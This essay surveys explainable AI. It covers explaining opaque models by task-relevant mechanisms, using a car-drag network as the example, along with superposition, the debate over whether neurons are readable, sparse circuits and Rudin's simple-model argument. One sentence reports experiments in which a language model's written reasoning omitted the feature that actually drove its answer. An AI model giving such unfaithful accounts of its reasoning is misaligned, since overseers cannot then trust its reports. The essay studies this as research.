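# Explaining opaque AI models by their task-relevant mechanisms, invariances and causal relations

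## What it means to explain a model without making it transparent

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for a machine-learning model's outputs. This is needed because most of the strongest models are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't explain what those numbers do. Some researchers want a complete account of what such a network computes. Others would settle for an account of only the parts that bear on a particular purpose. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) argues for the narrower aim, mostly with examples from fluid mechanics.

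### Inside a network that predicts drag

A car's drag coefficient measures how strongly the air resists the car, after correction for speed and frontal area. Engineers can measure it in a wind tunnel or compute it with a detailed airflow simulation, but both are slow. A neural network can learn from many such simulations to estimate the coefficient from the car's shape alone. The network in *HGPTrans* (2026) takes a car's surface mesh, which represents the body as small flat facets, and returns a drag coefficient in about 0.293 seconds, several orders of magnitude faster than a high-fidelity simulation. It has about 2.49 million parameters, which are numbers fixed during training.

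The network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers the layers produce for a particular car are called activations, and the activations of one layer form a vector. A representation is the way these vectors encode information about the car, such as the length of its tail or the slope of its windscreen. Training does not require the network to keep tail length in one place, so it may be spread across hundreds of activations that also encode other information. One form of this is called superposition.

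The accuracy of such a network is easy to measure. *Car Drag Coefficient Prediction from 3D Point Clouds* (2026) reports an R² of 0.9528 for a different network of similar size, so its predictions account for about 95% of the variation in drag among the test cars. That network cuts the car into slices and reads them in order from front to back, whereas the HGPTrans network treats the mesh as a graph of connected points. Two networks can get similar scores on test cars while computing their predictions quite differently, and the scores don't reveal that difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, similarly distinguishes behavioural study, which uses pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which uses the parameters and activations that turn inputs into outputs. It adds that of two models with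 identical behaviour, one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on a brittle shortcut. With drag, the difference might show only when somebody designs a car unlike those in the training set.

A model is opaque when people cannot work out its behaviour by inspecting its parameters and activations. An engineer could print all 2.49 million parameters of the drag network and still not know why one hatchback has more drag than another. A model can be opaque in this sense even when all its numbers are visible, which is why Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box". In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* he says of the numbers inside, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

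An explanation is faithful when it describes what the model computes. If the network's estimate depended on the height of the roof, then "it scored badly because of the steep rear window" is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to an aerodynamicist. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model's written reasoning was unfaithful because it never mentioned a feature shown to drive the model's answer.

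To intervene is to set a variable to a chosen value and observe what follows. For example, a researcher might lengthen the tail of the mesh by five centimetres, change nothing else, and run the network again. The variable can also be an activation inside the network. Interventions are the main check on faithfulness, though an imperfect one, because changing a feature that the model relies on should change its output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a warning from neuroscience. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet a bird that permanently loses the region recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream, which made the silenced region look more necessary than it was. In artificial networks, a component can instead look less necessary than it is, because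 later components may partly compensate when researchers switch it off.

### The proposal

Vinuesa and colleagues observe that powerful models may learn representations that are efficient for the machine but unintuitive for people. Their examples are systems that solve a control or design problem in a latent space, a compressed internal description with few dimensions, where the physical causes of the solution are hard to identify. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly observe that expressive models in general often get their accuracy from complicated correlations that people find hard to interpret.

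Efficiency alone cannot be what makes a representation hard to read. Elsewhere in the same paper, Vinuesa and colleagues present compression as a way to make a representation easier to read. They sketch a network that compresses a video of a swinging pendulum to two numbers, the angle and its rate of change, which are the coordinates a physicist would pick.

They therefore recommend that explanation work with the "mechanisms, invariances, and causal relations that matter for the task at hand", and say it need not decode everything else. They base this on a view from recent philosophy and methodology of science that people understand a system when they can reason reliably about it in new situations without redoing the whole calculation. Such understanding leaves things out on purpose. For example, in their telling, Galileo's constant gravity described real falling objects less accurately than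 Aristotle's density-based account, but it captured a principle, and physicists could add air resistance later.

Their central claim is that a model may stay opaque inside and still yield explanations sufficient for scientific insight, design decisions or certification (a documented judgement that a system meets stated requirements). How much explanation is enough depends on risk, context and intended use, so they want each field to set its own standards and see little point in a universal measure of interpretability.

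Scientific explanations ordinarily leave out some detail. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which concerns simulations made up of interacting agents, likewise allows an explanation by mechanism to stop at whatever level suits the modeller, provided the modeller has first specified the phenomenon. "The task at hand" must also be specific enough to determine which details an explanation may drop. Deciding which of two tails to put on a saloon car is specific enough, but "understand drag" is too vague.

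### What each kind of explanation would tell a car designer

Vinuesa and colleagues do not define "mechanism" or "invariance". Here, a mechanism means a set of parts of the model whose interactions produce a stated behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, requires explanations of this kind to identify particular internal variables and pathways, fit with explanations of other parts, predict what happens on new examples, and be tested by intervention.

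For the drag network, physics suggests a candidate. With air of unit density, the drag coefficient is

$$c_d = \frac{2}{v^2 A}\left(\int p\,(\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{i})\,dS + \int \boldsymbol{\tau}\cdot\mathbf{i}\,dS\right)$$

where *v* is the speed of the air, *A* the frontal area, *p* the pressure on each patch of the body, **n** the direction in which that pressure pushes, **i** the direction of the flow, and **τ** the friction of the air along the surface. The first integral adds up pressure and the second adds up friction. In *Geometric Operator Learning with Optimal Transport* (2025) the researchers dropped the friction term for cars of this kind, on the ground that pressure dominates in such fast flow over a large body.

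An engineer might therefore guess that the network's early layers estimate something like the pressure on each patch, and that the later layers add the patches up. Air pressing on the back of a car pushes it forward, so if certain activations stand for pressure at the rear, raising them should lower the predicted drag by roughly the amount the formula gives. If the prediction does not change that way, the guess is wrong. The network could instead be sorting cars into body styles and adjusting an average drag for each.

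A model is invariant to a change if the change leaves its output the same. Binkyte and colleagues insist that any claim of invariance specify the admissible changes, because no model is invariant in general. A car's drag coefficient stays the same if the car is mirrored left to right, if its coordinates are shifted two metres along the road, or if its surface is given a finer mesh. Anybody can check whether the network's prediction also stays the same by running it on both versions, without examining its internals. But a network that returned 0.30 for every car would pass all three checks. This is presumably why Binkyte and colleagues define explainability as *selective* invariance, in which the output stays the same under irrelevant changes and responds to relevant ones in a predictable and meaningful way.

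A causal relation is a dependence that holds when someone intervenes to change one variable. "Shortening the tail raises the drag" could describe such a relation in the network or in the air. As a claim about the network, it means that the output rises when an engineer shortens the tail in the mesh. As a claim about the air, it means that a real car with a shorter tail meets more resistance, which only a wind tunnel or a trusted simulation can confirm. *HGPTrans* gives a rough idea of how far the two agree. When it compared pairs of variants of a car, the network predicted the direction of the drag change correctly for 86.9% of the sedan pairs and 88.3% of the SUV pairs. This is more useful to a designer than an R², because designing consists of making changes. But for about one pair in eight, anyone who relied on the network would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

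### Concessions and gaps

Vinuesa and colleagues say that explanations can be illusory. An attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, is not automatically an explanation, and words such as "attending" or "reasoning" can obscure what a network computes. In car aerodynamics, it is easy to mistake such a map for an explanation. In *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026), attribution maps for an aerodynamic network highlight the front of the car where the air comes to rest, the zones at the rear where the flow separates from the body, and the underbody. An aerodynamicist would name the same places, which makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to how the network makes its predictions. Testing faithfulness would require altering those regions and checking whether the prediction changes as the maps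 imply.

Mengaldo had earlier reason to be wary of explanation tools. National University of Singapore's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026) describes a study he co-wrote that applied several of them to one model's reading of the same electrocardiogram. The tools highlighted different parts of the signal, so at most one can have explained the reading completely.

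An explanation can be faithful and still be useless if it does not match the concepts that engineers or regulators reason with. The field has little evidence on whether its explanations are useful to people. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 XAI papers and found that 126, or 0.7%, backed their claims with tests on people, according to Bug's Croatian report *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. They had expected 30 to 40%.

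Vinuesa and colleagues illustrate the claim that partial explanation can be *sufficient*, but they give no general argument for it. Their best illustration, which also concerns drag, comes from the control of a turbulent flow. Researchers used SHAP, an attribution method that divides credit among inputs using a rule from game theory, to find the flow structures that most influenced a model's predictions. Although the model itself stayed opaque, a second system trained to act on those structures cut drag more than a system trained to minimise drag directly.

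This is decent evidence about design, where an engineer can measure the drag afterwards and a wrong explanation leads to a failed trial. It is much weaker evidence about certification, where the worry is conditions nobody has tried yet. The National University of Singapore describes the paper as a proposed framework, reports no newly tested system, and expects explanations to strengthen existing safety assessments without replacing them.

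Vinuesa and colleagues also treat attribution as closer to causation than the method alone warrants. They say that a gradient-based version of SHAP identifies causal importance in the flow, but Barez and colleagues put SHAP among the methods that show which inputs matter without showing how the model uses them.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the claim about scientific insight. In its account, a model approximates a phenomenon, and an explanation approximates the model. Reliability compares the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes, while faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would leave that question open. Suppose the cars with slim mirrors in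 a training set also happened to have long tails. A network could predict drag from the mirrors, and a faithful explanation would report the mirrors, even though the tails caused most of the difference in drag.

Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can supply a hypothesis, if outside theory or evidence makes it worth taking seriously. By September, Mengaldo's own position was similar. He called an explanation of the model "only a lead", which experiments, simulations and established science must then follow up. The January abstract had made a stronger claim, describing the extraction of causal mechanisms. The proposal's claim to offer insight seems defensible if that means a hypothesis worth testing, but doubtful if it means a finding.

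### Which premises an experiment can settle

Testing whether machine codes are unintuitive requires human participants. Researchers could show engineers the drag network's activations for a hundred cars and ask them to predict its output for the next one.

Whether a particular mechanism, invariance or causal relation holds is also an empirical question, and Hu and colleagues help clarify what counts as evidence. An analyst may be able to recover tail length from a layer's activations even if the network doesn't use it. If changing that information changes the output, the network does use it, but its role remains uncertain. It might contribute to an estimate of pressure, or only help distinguish saloons from estates. If a second network, trained from a different random start, does the same job with different parts, the explanation may belong at a more abstract level than the parts.

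The advice to explain only what matters for the task is a judgement about purposes. No measurement could show that a designer ought to care about tails and not about mirrors. Basing the level of explanation on risk also requires a judgement, since somebody has to decide how bad an unnoticed error would be and who should bear the consequences.

Whether an explanation is sufficient is partly a judgement and partly an empirical question. Vinuesa and colleagues' claim is hard to refute because they set no standard that an explanation could fail to meet. Suppose a manufacturer requires an explanation to let an engineer predict, for nine out of ten new tail designs, which way the network's drag estimate will move. Choosing nine out of ten is a judgement, but some engineers could test in an afternoon, using some meshes, whether the explanation meets that standard. The explanation could fail this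 test even if the network still predicts drag well.

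## Why efficient representations are hard to read, and whether they must be

The efficient codes that Vinuesa and colleagues have in mind can be hard to read for at least three reasons. The network may store features in overlapping directions, mix them in arbitrary proportions, or compress its input into quantities that have no name. Since October 2026, researchers have argued over how much trained networks do these things.

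### More features than dimensions

Suppose the drag network has to record which of five fittings a car has: a roof rack, a rear spoiler, a tow bar, side steps or a bull bar. The obvious code uses five activations, one per fitting. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a network does when it has fewer activations than features. Their toy model squeezes a list of features **x** into a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild the list:

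$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the model stores one feature. Multiplying by *W* compresses the features into the short vector. Multiplying that vector by the transpose of *W* reads each feature back by measuring how far the vector points in that feature's direction. The bias **b** adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU turns negative readings into zero. Training adjusts *W* and **b** until the output resembles the input.

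With five features and two dimensions, the model can point its five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Any two features then interfere by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the rest. If the fittings go round the pentagon in the order listed above, and the bias is −0.309, the readings come out like this:

| Fitting | Car with a rack: raw reading | After bias and ReLU | Car with a rack and a tow bar: raw reading | After bias and ReLU |
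|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof rack | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| Rear spoiler | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| Tow bar | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| Side steps | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bull bar | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The code works for the car with only a roof rack. The bias removes the false readings for the neighbours, and although it also lowers the true reading to 0.691, the model can restore that to 1 by making all five directions about 20% longer and adjusting the bias to match. It fails for the car with a rack and a tow bar. Each of these fittings nearly cancels the other, so both readings vanish, while the spoiler, which sits between them on the pentagon, gets 0.309 from each and is detected on a car that doesn't have one. Neighbouring pairs survive (a rack and a spoiler both read 1.309 before the bias), but five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

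So the code is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each fitting independently appears on one car in a hundred, then 98% of the cars that have any fitting have exactly one, and the model makes few mistakes. If each appears on half of the cars, only 16% of the cars with any fitting have exactly one, and the model would do better to store two fittings accurately and drop the other three. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and in the toy model it appears when features are rare enough.

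Superposition makes single activations hard to interpret. In the pentagon, the horizontal activation is 1 for a roof rack, 0.309 for a spoiler or a bull bar, and −0.809 for a tow bar or side steps. A researcher who looked at that activation alone would find a polysemantic neuron, meaning a unit that produces one activation but responds to unrelated things. Superposition is more useful in larger networks. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, a tenth of the interference in the pentagon, so a layer of that size can represent far more than 1,000 rare features.

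If superposition is the problem, reading single neurons won't work, and researchers must first decompose the activations. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They then study those directions instead of the neurons.

### Arbitrary mixtures

Features can be hard to read even when there is plenty of room. Suppose one activation holds a car's tail length and another the slope of its windscreen, with values 2 and 1, and the next layer computes 3 × tail + 1 × slope = 7. Now rotate the pair of activations by 45 degrees, and rotate the pair of weights to match. The activations become 0.71 and 2.12, the weights become 1.41 and 2.83, and the result is still 7. The same holds for every other car. In general, for any rotation *R*,

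$$W_2\,\mathbf{h} = (W_2R^{-1})(R\,\mathbf{h})$$

so anybody can rotate the activations **h** of a linear layer, un-rotate the next layer's weights *W*₂, and get a network with different numbers throughout and identical outputs. Training has little reason to prefer the version in which tail length has an activation to itself.

In this example, two features share two dimensions, so they don't overlap, yet each activation responds to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that many researchers and funders confuse superposition with polysemanticity. It quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. By Nanda's definitions, superposition in neurons always produces polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when the features line up with directions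 other than the neurons.

An arbitrary mixture of features is easier to undo than superposition because it loses no information. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) draws on theory that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features of their data up to a linear transformation. If so, a researcher needs only the right matrix, a linear alignment map, to unmix them. Known symmetries of the task, such as the fact that a mirrored car is still a car, can also rule out some mixtures.

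The freedom to rotate activations mostly ends where a layer applies ReLU, or a similar function, to each one separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the results differ, the network's outputs would change. This is some reason to treat the neurons that follow such a step as natural units, and it doesn't apply to an arbitrary direction in a linear layer. The recent dispute is about a separate question, whether people can read those units.

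### Quantities without names

Compression adds a difficulty that no rotation can fix, because it determines how many numbers the network uses but not what they mean. Vinuesa and colleagues hope that their pendulum network will settle on the angle and its rate of change, but an accurate reconstruction does not require that pair. The network could instead use the energy of the swing and how far through the swing the pendulum is, which a physicist would also accept. It could also use a pair that no physicist would choose, such as the angle plus the cube of its rate of change, and the rate of change plus the cube of that first number. The network can recover the angle and the rate exactly by subtracting one cube and then the other, so it can rebuild the video just as well.

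The pendulum is an easy case because we already know which variables to look for. A network that compresses the turbulent wake behind a car might learn a variable that captures how the rear window, wheels and underbody jointly disturb the air. That variable could be real, useful and stable across training runs, yet have no name in aerodynamics. An engineer would then have to learn a new concept using only the network's behaviour.

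### The cat-and-car neuron

The pentagon shows that a network *can* store features in superposition. For years the most famous evidence that real networks do so was a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. The neuron, labelled 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made the example famous, took it back in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his essay for the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues that the field misread its standard examples and that most neurons in modern networks are readable as they are.

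According to Cammarata, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as the narrowing face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that researchers used to study a neuron by having an optimiser draw the picture that excited it most. This was misleading because the training images contained so many cats and dogs that the optimiser tended to fill its pictures with whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron responded to. Cammarata's team restricted the optimiser to the ways in which real images excite neuron 4e:55, and also examined what suppresses it. They found that fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat excite it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

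Cammarata has since softened the claim. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that, in a revision of 30 October, the neuron is still described as detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as what they have in common. The two descriptions predict different responses. A plain V-shape detector should fire about as strongly for a V drawn on white paper as for a cat. If the neuron fires more strongly for the cat, "V shape" describes only part of what it responds to.

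Any list of objects has something in common if one looks long enough. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that an apparent jumble can be orderly, but it also shows how easily a clever observer could see a pattern that isn't there. One can guard against this by testing predictions about new cases. If the neuron really tracks Italian products, it should fire for an untested Italian espresso machine and not for a Swedish shotgun.

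The reinterpretation of another InceptionV1 circuit has better evidence, because it rests on interventions and not only on a new look at some pictures. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019 and published it as their example of superposition. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He reports that his team traced and cut the connections and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely, with matching left and right sides. Their signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. This conclusion removes what Cammarata says was the only published circuit of this kind.

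Instead of superposition, he proposes what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training from its original function into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the first and last of these.

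The two theories differ on what happens when a network runs short of neurons. Superposition predicts that unrelated features will share neurons because they are seldom active together, while recursive generalisation predicts that similar features will merge into coarser ones. Cammarata tested this on an InceptionV1 layer with 480 neurons. By his account, he cut the layer to 10 neurons and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable but more general. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. He also trained an updated InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a factor of 300, and says the network was broadly legible across that range.

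These are good experiments, but they don't refute the toy model. The toy model packs features together only when they are rare, so a fair test would also need to measure how often the 480 features occur at the same spot in a photograph. Early vision may also have unusually many features that can sensibly be merged, such as curves at neighbouring angles, because they resemble one another. A language model that has to store thousands of unrelated facts may have fewer.

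### Counting the neurons with one job

Cammarata's figures for language models have attracted the most attention. A neuron can do one thing when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, and each end of this range is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

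The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% comes from GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a more useful comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The network had not changed, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points each way, which is small compared with the rise.

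Some of the rise may come from the standard used to judge neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how far down into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and the steam engines of the period, which one auditor might count as one theme and another as three. In small samples that he studied more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He treats all of these figures as rough indications.

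He also gives cases in which an apparent mixture turned out not to be one. In a frontier language model he found a neuron that fired for "pr", for strings of encoded web addresses and for some Bengali text. thezvi quotes his explanation that the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and so did the Bengali once translated. Other neurons track things that take a whole phrase to describe, such as the feeling of being proved right when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive version. Readers understand that description at once, so a quantity can sometimes be described even when no single word names it.

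Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that one may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. This objection would hold even if all of Cammarata's labels were correct. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

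Other critics were harsher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers could give 90% of neurons a sensible label and still be able to follow very little of the computation.

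### The companion paper and the replies

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not directly check the 90% figure. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks.

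The paper does much to answer the charge of looseness, because it tests descriptions by what they predict. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The writing test is demanding, since a description that merely rationalised a list of examples would be a poor guide to writing text with a stronger effect.

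In the most informative test, which measured faithfulness, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the written description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture most of what the neurons contribute when they fire strongly. The 95% figure is less impressive, because a description that gets only the topic right could do well against random text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

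The restriction to strong activations would matter less if weak ones did nothing. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations at each step, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took this 2.9% as a fixed allowance and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to stay within it. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models the required share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models themselves grew much faster than the share shrank, so the number of neurons at work on each token rose:

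| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person reading one neuron description a minute would need more than two working years to read about a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, a sub-network that handles every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left alone. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they report for the other experts.

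These counts cover everything a model does with a token. A single task needs far fewer neurons. About a hundred are enough to control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. This is encouraging for Vinuesa and colleagues' approach, because focusing on one task reduces what has to be explained much more than better labels do.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", a connection that is easy to miss if one looks only at what makes the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two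 unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the layers add their results to one shared running vector, so they have to use the same coordinates. Rotation could still mathematically produce a new mixture at some points in a network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread out and still readable.

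Since this autumn, it has been hard to argue that most neurons in large language models are arbitrary mixtures, at least when they fire strongly. Superposition could still be common among weak activations, or in the running vector, where the case for studying neurons does not apply. The models also remain opaque in that nobody can yet predict what one will do by reading a few hundred thousand neuron labels and tracing how the neurons combine.

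### What legibility costs when it is trained in

If an ordinary network is too hard to read, developers can try to train one that is easier to read. The pentagon suggests that such a network will be less efficient, because it needs five dimensions to keep five features apart, while a network using superposition can represent them in two.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off between efficiency and readability. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights, which are the strengths of connections between neurons, to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could connect to only a few others, so the network could not easily spread a feature over many neurons.

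To test whether this helped, they set 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they cut the network down to the smallest circuit they could find that still performed it, fixing the removed units at their average activations. At equal overall accuracy, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

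Some of the circuits were small enough to follow by eye. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type forward, so the model outputs the matching mark. A different circuit decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the preceding text. From this the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Predicting a failure nobody had looked for makes this explanation much more valuable than if it only fit the model's successes.

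Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by the standards of current language models. Part of the extra computation is due to hardware, because AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and run little faster when zeros are scattered at random. Better chips or more regular patterns of zeros could reduce that part. The rest may result from doing without overlapping codes.

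To get around this inefficiency, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two at each layer, so that researchers could study the sparse model and apply the findings to the dense one. Their results on this are preliminary. The sparse model might also do the same job in a different way, which again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful to the dense model.

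Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that a model can also become easier to read without becoming less efficient. He used improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and says that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. This doesn't really conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, because he got neurons that people can label, while they got complete circuits small enough to check from input to output. Having such circuits is a stronger property, and it seems to be the one that makes a model less efficient.

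Whether the extra computation is acceptable depends on the model. A thousandfold increase rules out a frontier language model. But the drag network from the HGPTrans study takes 0.293 seconds per car, so if the same factor applied, an estimate would take about five minutes. That would still be much faster than a high-fidelity simulation, and a manufacturer who needed to show a regulator how the estimate arises might find it well worth the wait.

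### Simple models that may already exist

Cynthia Rudin makes a more radical argument in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019): people often don't need the opaque model. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and can use more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a rule list that an algorithm found in data from a Florida county. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no new arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge could learn it in a minute.

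Rudin thinks such cases are common, and her reason has to do with how many good models there are. For a given set of data, take the best model in some large class and allow a small loss of accuracy θ. The Rashomon set contains every model that stays within the allowance:

$$R(\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $L(f)$ is the error of model *f* on the data, and $f^*$ is the best model in the class. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event; the statistician Leo Breiman had borrowed it in 2001 for the observation that very different models often fit the same data equally well.

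If the outcome depends partly on luck, as whether someone is arrested again surely does, no model can predict it very well, and many models will come about equally close to the best, so the Rashomon set is large. Simple models are scattered through the space of all models, so most complicated models have a simple one nearby that makes almost the same predictions. A large enough region of good models is therefore likely to contain a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) makes this argument precise. If the Rashomon set includes a ball of a certain radius, and every point in the space lies within that radius of a simple model, then the set contains at least one simple model.

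Both conditions can fail. If the outcome depends on the input in a complicated way but with almost no noise, the Rashomon set may be small because few models come close to the best. And for some inputs, there may be no simple model near a good one. Even when a simple model is proven to exist, it still has to be found, and searching through all possible rule lists can take a great deal of computing.

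The conditions hold best for tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age, blood pressure or number of missed payments. People have done the hard part of the representation before the model is trained. Semenova and colleagues also suggest comparing several quite different algorithms, which is easy to do. If they all reach similar accuracy, that is a sign that the Rashomon set is large. Anyone planning to buy an opaque model for tabular data should probably make this comparison first.

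Another of Rudin's arguments, which bears directly on Vinuesa and colleagues, is that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and could replace it. This is a strong objection to presenting a short summary as an account of everything a model does, but a weaker one to an explanation with a narrow scope. For example, a statement of how the drag estimate responds to tail length in saloons between four and five metres long could be exact within those limits and still not replace a network that also handles vans.

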